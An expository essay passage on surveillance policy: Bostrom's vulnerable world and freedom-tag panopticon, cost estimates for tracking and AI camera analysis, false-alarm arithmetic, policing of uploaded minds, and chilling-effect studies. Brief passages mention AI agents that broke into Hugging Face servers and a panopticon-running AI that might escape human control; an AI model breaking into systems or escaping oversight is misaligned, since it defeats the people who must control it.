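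Readers still disagree about which passage to give more weight. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats surveillance as Bostrom's recommendation. Commenters objected that he only analyses it, and the essayist conceded some loose wording but pointed to the policy summary. Both sides can agree that if a Type-1 technology appears and nothing else protects people from it, a state would need to be able to watch everyone. The dispute that matters for policy is how likely those two conditions are.

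### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates such a system with a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The Orwellian name is deliberate. The tag constantly uploads encrypted sound and video, and software interprets the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues in real time.

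If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and cars. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and people watch the officers. Encrypted messages would offer little protection, because the cameras would see what people typed and read.

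Bostrom writes that if the cost of watching one person for a year fell to about $140, the whole world could be kept under continuous watch for less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the bill would have been about $1.08 trillion a year, which is less than 1 per cent only if world output exceeds $108 trillion. Bostrom does not say how he measures output. At market exchange rates, the world economy in 2019 was worth somewhat under $90 trillion, which would put the cost at about 1.2 per cent. Adjusted for local prices, output was well above $108 trillion, and his claim holds. The difference is too small to affect his argument.

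The press left out a more important detail, that the cost recurs every year. Brown, in *How to Protect Humanity From the Invention That Inadvertently Kills Us All*, reports that fitting everyone with a tag would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if each tag cost $140, as though this were a one-off purchase. The paper's $140 is an annual figure that also covers running the system, so ten years would cost more than $10 trillion.

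Bostrom adds that if the system worked "as advertised", it would probably save money at this price even without any black ball, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. The saving would shrink if legislators used the cameras to enforce many petty rules that the police now ignore.

### From five cars to one phone bill

The cost of following a single suspect has already fallen far. In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided a case in which police had tracked a man's car for 28 days with a GPS device. One justice joked that the eighteenth-century equivalent would have been a very tiny constable hiding in a coach. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated what the alternatives to GPS would have cost.

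Having FBI agents follow a car through a city without the driver noticing costs an estimated $275 an hour. It takes about five agents in five cars, so that one of them is in position whichever way the suspect turns. An average agent's pay and benefits come to about $131,000 a year, or $50 an hour over 2,600 working hours, and each car adds $5 an hour in fuel and wear.

Machines then replaced most of the agents. In the 1980s the police used beepers, radio transmitters that let two agents in one car follow from a few miles behind, for $105 to $113 an hour. Two agents can fit a GPS device in an hour and remove it in another, and a company charges about $40 a month for the signal, so a month of tracking costs $240 in total. A phone company can report a customer's position without anyone leaving the office. Bankston and Soltani found, using prices from 2009, that the cheapest of three American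 carriers charged $30 a month for this.

Over 28 days, tracking a suspect costs $184,800 with the five cars, $240 with the GPS device and $30 through the phone company. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, a blog post about the same research, Soltani (2014) says that GPS is 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow the suspect. That figure is for a single day, when the labour of fitting the device makes up much of the cost. Over 28 days, GPS is 770 times cheaper than the five cars.

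Soltani concludes that high costs used to protect people from large-scale surveillance, and that once the cost approaches zero only outdated laws will limit it. His figures support the first claim better than the second. He and Bankston left out the price of the equipment, which is small per case when the police use it in many cases, and the time it takes to review the data. An analyst may need only an hour or two to review one suspect's data, but reviewing a whole country's would have required a huge number of analysts. The time needed to review the data therefore still protected most people long after collecting it had become cheap.

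### Letting software watch the cameras

Software can now do much of the reviewing. Suppose a government uses an AI model to analyse footage from 100 million security cameras, about one for every three or four Americans. At one frame every ten seconds, that is 3.15 million frames per camera each year. Assume that the model breaks each frame into 1,000 tokens, the small units in which it processes words and images, and that processing a million tokens costs $0.10. The analysis then costs $315 a year per camera, or about $31.5 billion for all of them.

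This covers only the software. The government would also need access to the cameras, which mostly belong to shops and homeowners, a network to carry the pictures, and people to act on the results. Looking once a second would cost ten times as much, although skipping unchanged frames could save most of that. A cheap model would make more mistakes than an expensive one.

How quickly the price will fall is uncertain. The earlier figures for training AI models suggest that a given result becomes about four times cheaper each year, through better chips (1.3 times) and better algorithms (about 3 times). A more optimistic assumption is that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year. The price of running a finished model may fall faster than training costs because developers learn to get the same ability from smaller models, or more slowly once sellers have no profit left to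 give up. The table shows the yearly bill for the 100 million cameras under three assumptions.

| How many times cheaper each year | Now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (better chips only) | $31.5 billion | $19 billion | $11 billion |
| 4 | $31.5 billion | $2 billion | $120 million |
| 10 | $31.5 billion | $315 million | $3 million |

A rich state could afford any of these amounts if it wanted the system badly enough. How fast the cost falls matters more for poorer states, city police forces and private companies, which could afford the amount in the bottom right-hand corner of the table but not those in the top row.

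The next table puts these methods on the same scale as Bostrom's panopticon.

| Method | What it records | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | One suspect's movements, and whatever he does in view | $2.4 million |
| GPS device | Where one car goes | $680 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | Where one phone is | $360 |
| Software looking at a camera every ten seconds | What happens in front of one camera | $315 |
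| Panopticon at Bostrom's price | Nearly everything one person does | $140 |

The prices come from different years and leave out different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The last row is a target that present technology is far from meeting. A tag with four cameras, each analysed once a second, would need 40 times as much processing as one camera analysed every ten seconds, or about $12,600 per person a year. Reaching $140 would require the price to fall by a factor of 90. That would take two years if it fell tenfold each year, a little over three years if it fell fourfold, and 17 years if only the chips improved. The tag and the staff would cost extra.

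### Eight thousand false alarms for each plotter

Cheap software still has to distinguish plotters from everyone else. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an act of mass destruction. A detector flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which would be impressive accuracy for software that infers intentions from video. It finds 990 plotters but also flags about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 8,000 for every plotter it finds. A flagged person therefore has only about a 0.012 per cent chance of being a plotter. The chance is this small, despite the low error rate, because there are about 8 million innocent people for every plotter.

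In Bostrom's system, an officer checks each of the software's alarms before anyone is arrested, and this changes the numbers a great deal. Suppose the officers recognise 99 per cent of the plotters the software sends them, which leaves 980.

| Share of false alarms the officers wrongly confirm | Innocent people still under suspicion | For each plotter |
|---|---|---|
| No second check | 8 million | 8,000 |
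| 10% | 800,000 | 800 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 |

Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio here, the officers could wrongly confirm no more than about 1.2 per cent of the false alarms. At that rate, nearly 100,000 innocent people would go to prison.

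The second check works this well only if the officers' mistakes are mostly independent of the software's. If both judge the same video, both may flag a farmer who is mixing fertiliser in his barn. Officers would do better with different information, such as the farmer's purchase records or his answer to a question, but getting it means intruding further on someone who has probably done nothing wrong.

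It also lets more plotters through. The software misses 10 of the 1,000, and the officers wrongly clear another 10. Missing 20 plotters might be tolerable if each could destroy a building, but the system would have failed if any one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 1,000, it would need about a 99.999 per cent chance of stopping each one.

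The number of false alarms also depends on how often the software makes a judgement. An error rate of 0.1 per cent a year would give officers 8 million false alarms a year to check. Tags that analyse everything their wearers do might easily produce that many in a day. The average person would then come under suspicion once every 1,000 days, or about every three years. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the officers would need about 490 million hours a year. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani give for an FBI agent, this would cost $24 billion, or about $3 for each person on Earth. That is trivial compared with the cost of the rest of the system, and the main burden would fall on innocent people. Even if officers wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a thousand, the police would question or detain 8,000 innocent people every day, nearly 3 million a year.

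In a note, Bostrom suggests that randomly chosen citizens could replace the officers. A hundred of them would watch each anonymised clip, which would go to the authorities if at least ten found it suspicious. With 8 million alarms a day, everyone on Earth, children included, would have to watch a clip every ten days. The share of false alarms that reached the authorities would depend heavily on how easily viewers became suspicious. If each viewer had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding an innocent clip suspicious, about 3 per cent of false alarms would reach them, but if that chance were 10 per cent, more than half would.

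### Would anyone use a black ball?

One objection to the vulnerable world argument is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation. Most terrorists have goals, such as territory, revenge or the release of prisoners, that they would not achieve in a ruined world. Governments can deter some of them and negotiate with others. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and they may be too isolated or incompetent to achieve it.

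Bostrom replies that a tiny share of the world's population is still a lot of people. One in a million would be 8,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Incompetence protects the world only while mass destruction is difficult, and the hypothesis is about a technology that makes it easy. No small group has devastated civilisation so far, which is good evidence that no existing technology makes this easy, but weak evidence about technologies that nobody has invented yet.

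The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a black ball exists. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) looks for what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that almost anyone could follow and whose results would be almost impossible to control. He contrasts this with the Friendly World Hypothesis, the view that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if states remain as weak as they are now. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, held this view for most of his life but has come to doubt it.

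Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin protective layer. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the deserts alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly. The example shows that a civilisation could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it, but it gives no reason to think that Earth is one. He grants that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology anyone might ever invent.

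### Vaccines instead of cameras

A second group of critics accepts that black balls may exist but prefers other protection. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the essayist argues that good vaccines, protective equipment or drugs could defeat an engineered germ without surveillance. A commenter objected that a germ that masks and vaccines could stop was never a black ball, because Bostrom defines a Type-1 technology as one that makes devastation extremely likely by default. The essayist replied that this makes surveillance necessary merely by definition.

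Both are right about the logic, but that leaves open how often a defence will be ready in time when someone discovers a terrible weapon. The essayist expects the answer to depend on cost. If it costs an attacker $5 to infect one person, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be cheap enough to cope. Another commenter pointed out that the attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, whereas the defence may have to work everywhere all the time. A vaccine also protects nobody until it has been made and distributed. On the other hand, far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and they have far more money.

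Bostrom lists narrower measures that would cover part of the danger. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. They could also check the backgrounds of people who work with the most dangerous germs, license amateur biologists and protect whistleblowers. These measures would affect thousands of people rather than billions, but he warns that they would protect only against particular threats and perhaps only for a time. Nielsen suggests changing incentives, for instance with a danger tax on AI companies, so that firms profit more from protective technology and less from risky technology.

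### What the watchers might miss

The panopticon could also fail to prevent attacks. Bostrom says that its success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from harmless activity. Software could easily spot a man assembling glass, metal and a battery on his kitchen table if it had been trained to recognise that combination as a bomb. If the weapon were new, there would be no earlier plots to train the software on. Someone would have to describe the weapon to the engineers doing the training, and so to thousands of people who might leak the secret or use it.

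Plotters would adapt too. Image-recognition software is easy to fool, and determined plotters would look for ways to disguise a laboratory as a kitchen. They might also infiltrate the system by getting jobs as freedom officers. If the system had never failed, governments would be tempted to stock fewer vaccines and plan less for disasters, so the first failure would do more damage.

Supporters may also be too optimistic about how governments would behave. Bostrom's calculation assumes that the state would use its cameras for the purpose that justified them. The essayist observes that economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because a small, well-organised group benefits. A state that could watch everyone could stay in power without preventing pandemics.

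Each of these doubts lowers the chance that the system would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a Type-1 technology appears this century, a 30 per cent chance that no narrower measure would contain it, and a 50 per cent chance that the panopticon would then stop every attack. The chance that the system would prevent a catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 per cent. Anyone who considered only the first figure would overestimate the system's value by a factor of more than six. A 1.5 per cent chance of saving more than a billion lives is still worth a great deal, and Bostrom could reasonably answer that governments spend heavily on smaller benefits. But the calculation leaves out the chance that the system itself leads to a permanent tyranny.

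### Does the argument reach AI?

In a footnote, Bostrom classes the race to build superintelligence as a Type-2a danger. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival who accepts more risk. Only a few companies and states face this choice today, because only they have the data centres. Making everyone wear a camera would not change these developers' incentives. Bostrom finds it unclear how domestic surveillance could help with Type-2a dangers, and thinks it could just as easily make them worse by strengthening rival states. He sees more promise in binding agreements that states can verify. As long as dangerous projects need large clusters, his argument therefore supports inspecting data centres and gives almost no support to watching the population.

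He also says that restricting access to materials is a good way to deal with some threats but fails when the ingredients are everywhere, as glass and batteries are. Large clusters of AI chips are not so widely available, but dangerous AI could stop requiring them if better algorithms let a few ordinary computers do the work of a data centre, or if a developer published a model that was dangerous to run. AI would then become a Type-1 danger, and the case for watching individuals would apply to it.

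Bostrom's point about timing does not apply equally to these two cases. The computing power needed for a given ability can be measured and usually falls over years, so an authority would have some warning before people could train such a model at home. It would not need to build a panopticon now, although a sudden discovery could shorten the warning. There is no such warning when a model is published. Thousands of people could copy it on the first day, much as they could read the blogger's instructions in Bostrom's example. The easiest protection is to stop the developer from publishing a dangerous model, which requires an authority to watch the developer.

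Freedom tags would be poor at finding forbidden AI work. Someone starting a forbidden training run makes the same hand movements as someone starting a lawful one, and both have code on their screens. To tell the two apart, the software would have to read and understand the code, which it could do more easily on the computer itself. AI agents don't wear tags, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face ran on servers, where no camera in anyone's home would have seen them.

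Nielsen nevertheless thinks surveillance might be a better goal than safe AI. Proving that one AI system is safe does not help if somebody else builds a dangerous one, whereas a good surveillance system could detect the dangerous project whoever ran it. He calls for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks and give very strong guarantees of liberty and privacy. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems operate with little outside oversight or competition, because he takes this to mean that designers have not yet tried some obvious improvements. He leaves the design to later work.

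Any such design would have to deal with the risk from its own software. The panopticon needs an AI system that monitors billions of cameras and can send armed police to anyone's door. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, AI safety researchers all agree that connecting an AI to so much data and force would be a disaster. A commenter objected that nobody had asked the researchers, and that many would welcome it if the AI reliably shared human goals. The essayist admitted he had no survey but replied that an AI which reliably shared human goals would make everything go well almost by definition. Nobody yet knows how to build one, so a government that set up the panopticon to prevent runaway AI would have to run it with an AI that might escape human control.

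## Uploads: enforcing rules on minds that can be copied

Cameras in every home would also miss crimes against uploaded minds, which would happen inside computers. Uploads do not exist yet, so everything written about policing them is speculative. The ability to copy minds could make abuse easy to hide, but it could also give an authority as many loyal officers as it had computers to run them on.

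### From a brain to a program

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk on the economics of uploads, Hanson (2012) says that creating an upload would require a scan of a brain's fine structure and chemistry, models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and enough fast computers to run the resulting emulation.

Scanning in this detail destroys the brain, so researchers do it after death. They preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

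*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. A law on uploads would need a similar distinction, because an owner could claim that a captive mind was only a chatbot trained to sound like a person.

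### How far the work has come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The table summarises their findings for four species.

| Species | Neurons | Best map of the wiring | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete maps of the brain | Responses involved in feeding and grooming |
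| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tests of computing capacity |

When the map first came out, experts had fully checked 104 of the about 16,000 cells in the human sample. One team has run a network of 86 billion simulated neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But the team estimated the wiring from medical scans, which cannot show individual connections, so the network was not a copy of anyone's mind.

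In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, grooms its head, turns towards a smell and eats. Only the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons came from a real brain, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Software predicted which chemical each connection uses, and the modellers gave every neuron the same electrical properties. Another team published this brain model in 2024, and despite its simplicity it got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. Eon added the link between the brain and the virtual body but had not released it, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

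Later in the year hobbyists used a newer connectome to make virtual flies play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replies that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had learned a single music track and made little use of what it saw. He also points out that wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what a fly's brain does, whereas learning determines more of what the mammalian cortex does. Success with flies is therefore weak evidence that a wiring map would capture a particular person.

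Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That looks optimistic, since Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that just mapping one would take about five years and $100 million with the latest methods. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected the mapping to take up to 17 years and cost billions. The essay's author, who spent a year studying the subject, thinks the first human emulation is likely in the next few decades.

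### Copies, speed and missing memories

How hard an upload would be to copy depends on its size. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, an upload would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the combined memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. It could need far more if a faithful copy had to include individual molecules.

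In a data centre where each chip had its own 400-gigabit connection, copying an upload to another set of chips would take about six seconds. Sending it to another site over one such connection would take 7 to 14 hours. A thief could also carry it away on fewer than 90 large hard drives. The authority would therefore have little time to stop an illegal copy, and recovering one copy would not prove that no others existed.

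Speed also makes rules on uploads harder to enforce. Hanson assumes that an upload could run up to perhaps ten million times faster than a human brain, at a cost that rises in proportion. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience about 82 years between monthly inspections, so the next inspection could come too late.

The victim might also remember nothing. An owner could save an upload's state, torture a copy, delete it and restart the saved version. The restarted upload would truthfully tell an inspector that nobody had harmed it. Hanson describes a milder case in which a plumber makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor enjoys the rest of the day and remembers a life of leisure, although he and his copies spent nearly all their combined hours working. People dispute whether this wrongs anyone, but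 an inspector could not discover it by interviewing the survivor.

### Scanners and data centres as control points

An authority could control the making of the first copy much more easily. At present speeds, scanning one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the necessary facilities to modern chip plants, which are hard to hide. The authority could license each scan, check that the donor had consented and record who received the data. Hanson expects most uploads to descend from a few hundred people, even if the copies eventually number in the trillions, and licensing a few hundred scans would be manageable.

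Scanners may become less conspicuous. Better electron microscopes could cut the number needed tenfold or more. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue so they can image it with ordinary light instead of electrons. One such system costs $175,000 to $250,000 and has imaged whole mouse brains in a day, though far too coarsely to trace every connection. If sharper versions become as cheap, a private laboratory might be able to scan a brain unnoticed. A scanning licence would also do nothing about uploads that had already been stolen.

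Inspectors could then check data centres instead. An upload running on thousands of chips would far exceed the 16-H100 limit in the MIRI treaty, although an owner who accepted a very slow mind might use fewer chips by keeping most of it in cheaper storage. Total chip-hours would put an upper limit on how much life a site had hosted. They would not distinguish one mind running a thousand times faster from a thousand minds at ordinary speed, but memory use might, since a thousand minds would need a thousand times as much memory.

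### Shulman's police force of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that uploads could also solve the problem of whom to trust with enforcement. Copies of one saved mind start with the same motives, so an organisation could put some of them through psychological tests and staged temptations, and examine their software directly, to learn how the others would behave. Their values might diverge as they had different experiences, so the organisation would let each copy work only briefly before replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state.

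This requires people who would accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related uploads that will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. Some members might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening out. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Others might believe that deletion would kill them but accept it for the cause, as some soldiers accept death for their country.

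Competition would favour such groups. An employer could save an uploaded worker's state when she was most alert and run a fresh copy for every short job, which might multiply output several times. It could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Once competition had driven wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other uploads for computers. A country that banned these practices might soon have a much smaller economy than one that allowed them.

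Superorganisms would have a military advantage too. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first wins but loses 90 per cent of its own population. Ordinary people would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could capture more hardware and replace its dead with new copies. Punishing individual members would deter it no more than those losses would.

A state could staff its army, civil service and police with billions of copies of one trusted saved mind. Shulman suggests there might be as many police officers as other residents. These officers could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, enforce rules on experiments with uploads or protect a liberal constitution. Two states that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams. Software that both states had examined would protect the inspectors from tampering, and each inspector could independently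 alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages would be public and too short to contain a hidden code. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved version of themselves and forget what they had seen, so neither state would have to fear that they would use its secrets to attack it.

Such officers are reliable because they are loyal, but they could be loyal to almost any ruler. A dictator now depends on soldiers and clerks, some of whom may leak his plans or refuse to shoot. If he controlled the saved mind, he could test copies until he found one that would obey, then fill every post with copies of that one. Shulman warns that the result could be "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", an extreme case of lock-in. He expects superorganisms to make it easier for a single power to rule the world, which would reduce the danger from unrestrained competition but increase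 the danger that the ruler has terrible values. He advises choosing and testing the first uploads carefully, so that the groups copied from them inherit decent values.

Two problems remain even with good intentions. If the tests missed a flaw in the saved mind, every officer would share it, so their mistakes would not be independent. The force would also have to delete billions of minds to stay reliable, which might break the rules it was supposed to enforce on how uploads are treated.

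Running an upload would also be expensive at first. At the earlier price of $31,000 per chip, 4,500 chips would cost about $140 million, or $28 million a year if they lasted five years. An upload that worked day and night would replace about $440,000 worth of FBI agents' time a year, at $50 an hour. The hardware would have to become more than 60 times cheaper to match that, which would take about 16 years if its price-performance improved by 30 per cent a year.

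### Hanson's competitive economy

Hanson expects a more crowded world in which many owners and groups compete. He assumes light regulation because economists can predict competitive markets best and can use them as a baseline for judging a proposed rule. He also assumes that people can copy whole minds but cannot yet merge them or take them apart.

In this economy, firms copy the most productive workers until wages fall to roughly the cost of running a computer. Humans can no longer live on wages, but those who own property or shares grow rich because the economy doubles every month or even every week. Hanson roughly calculates that the richest individual would own 3 per cent of the world's wealth, compared with about 0.02 per cent when he spoke. That is very unequal, though far from one group owning everything. Uploads mostly live in teams of friends and colleagues who are copies of different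 people.

Hanson thinks only a "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling. A national ban would just move the work abroad. Narrower rules might be easier to enforce, because fast minds cannot hold a conversation over long distances without noticeable delays. To avoid these delays, two minds running 256 times faster than people would have to be within about 60 kilometres of each other. Hanson therefore expects uploads to gather in a few large cities, so inspectors would know where to look for most of them.

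Hanson also suggests making a clan, meaning all the copies of one person, legally responsible for its members. Fines and prison mean little to a copy that will end in an hour. If the other copies had to pay for its crime, they would have a reason to watch each other, and the state could watch them less. But this is collective punishment, and a copy made ten years ago may have no influence over one made yesterday. Clan liability would also work poorly against a superorganism whose members all supported the crime.

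The two writers disagree about where competition leads, and nobody can test either view without uploads. Shulman thinks an unregulated market would produce superorganisms, and eventually perhaps a single ruler. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the Singularity Institute's belief that one powerful mind will soon rule the world.

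### Would the computers be secure?

Hanson expects uploads to be obsessed with mind theft. A thief could interrogate or torture a stolen copy, or put it to work in competition with the original. He suggests that some people would respond by letting anyone copy them, with a few restrictions, which would leave less reason to steal a mind for its labour.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the danger depends heavily on whether owners can protect their computers. If they can, emulation seems comparatively safe, and publishing the technology makes it safer. If attackers can easily steal computing time, uploads are more likely to destabilise relations between states, and openness may make matters worse. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because they see some reason to think computers can be made secure, but the recent Hugging Face break-in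 is a reason to doubt that.

They also think it would probably be safer for uploads to arrive sooner, because computers would be slower and the change more gradual. If one upload needs thousands of chips, nobody can run a billion of them the following week. This counts against using scanners to delay the technology for long. If a ban held for 30 years and then failed, uploads could arrive when there was enough cheap hardware for a sudden population explosion.

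### Reading a mind in order to protect it

Anders Sandberg told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation could plausibly have a mind and moral rights. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy. If uploads may have rights, an inspector has to ask whether the mind in the computer is there willingly.

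She may not be able to answer this without reading the mind. Shulman proposes testing loyalty by examining software directly, which could also expose the upload's memories, opinions and secrets that friends had shared in confidence. Ordinary searches reveal what someone owns or has written down, but this one could reveal thoughts the upload had never expressed. Any copy she took as evidence would also be a copy of the person, which someone else might later run.

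Refusing inspection is no safer for the upload than allowing it. The right to privacy would belong to the upload, but the owner controls the computer and could invoke that right on the upload's behalf. A kidnapper could therefore keep inspectors out on the same grounds as a peaceful household.

Inspectors could enforce some of the rules without looking at anyone's thoughts. Counting chips and memory could reveal an army of copies, which is the more likely source of a catastrophe. Signed records could show that a computer was running an approved program that let each upload pause itself or call for help. A designer might also give uploads control over their own experience, so that a thief could delete them but not torture them. Inspectors would have to check that no owner had removed these protections.

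Inspectors could also interview uploads privately, choosing them at random from a complete register so that the owner could not present only a contented copy. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human inspector would experience each hour of the inspector's time as nearly six weeks. The inspector would therefore need to be an upload too, or use an AI whose reporting was restricted. Such an AI could also read the whole mind and disclose only whether it was a captive. The upload would have to trust whoever decided what the AI reported, since the same AI could report disloyalty instead.

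An owner who could edit an uploaded mind might make it sincerely content with its captivity. It would then pass any interview and never call for help. Inspectors might find the change by comparing the mind with an earlier saved state, but they would have to read both and distinguish the owner's edits from changes caused by ordinary experience, and no one can yet do that even for a fly.

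## What surveillance does to a free society

If an inspector could read an uploaded mind, the upload would have no private thoughts. Ordinary surveillance reveals much less, but it can still harm people who have broken no rule. Some will avoid lawful activities that might look suspicious. Officials can use what they learn against political opponents or for private ends. Governments can extend a system built for one purpose to others, which is called function creep. If detection becomes good enough, nobody can get away with breaking any rule, even a bad one.

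Researchers have measured some of these harms, but the last is still mostly theoretical because no state has watched its people closely enough to enforce every rule.

### Staying away from lawful reading

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of the authorities deters people from doing something legal. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count what people would have said or read if they had not felt watched. In 1978 Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar who helped develop the theory, called its assumptions about behaviour "most likely unprovable".

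In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that the agency was collecting telephone and internet data on a vast scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used the leaks to test whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He then compared the articles' monthly views before and after the leaks, from January 2012 to August 2014.

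| Articles | Change in views in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | Down almost 30% | Still rising slightly |
| The same without the article on Hamas | Down just under 20% | Falling, after rising before |
| The 31 most sensitive, also without Hamas | Down over 25% | Falling, after rising before |
| 25 articles about security agencies, for comparison | No significant change | No significant change |

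Penney removed the Hamas article because wars in Gaza distorted the results. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, against about 72,000 in an ordinary month. The articles about security agencies probably attract similar readers but are less embarrassing to look up. If people had lost interest in security, views of both groups of articles should have fallen.

Other news may still explain part of the difference. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn readers to articles on terrorism just before the leaks, so some of the later fall could be a return to normal. Everyone could hear about the leaks, so Penney had no group of unaffected readers to compare with those who were affected. For the full set of articles, the lasting decline also appears only after he removes the article on Hamas.

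Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney takes this as a sign of chilling, but it is below the midpoint of 3. The study is fairly good evidence that some readers stayed away from the topics at first, and weaker evidence that they stayed away for long.

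No one had to punish a reader to produce this effect. An authority that searched AI researchers' code or reading for signs of forbidden work could cause a similar reaction. The MIRI draft treaty is meant to deter some research, so part of the reaction would be intended. The harm would come if researchers also avoided related lawful topics, such as how dangerous models deceive their developers. A register of chips should have much less effect, since it does not record what anyone reads.

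### Informers in East Germany

The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees in the 1980s and 142,000 unofficial informers, who made up 0.84 per cent of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. Because of these reports, students could lose a university place and workers could lose a promotion or a job. Relatives of dissidents often got into trouble too. The Stasi also spread distorted stories about people, with enough truth in them to be believable.

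*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studied whether the damage from Stasi surveillance outlasted the East German regime. It compared counties on opposite sides of the borders between districts. The central government ran both sides in much the same way, but each district's Stasi office chose its own strategy. A simple comparison of places with many and few informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented.

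They also predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district, and used only the variation in these predictions, so an outbreak of dissent in one county would not affect its own predicted number. A household survey that began covering East Germans in June 1990 let them link people, including those who later moved, to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

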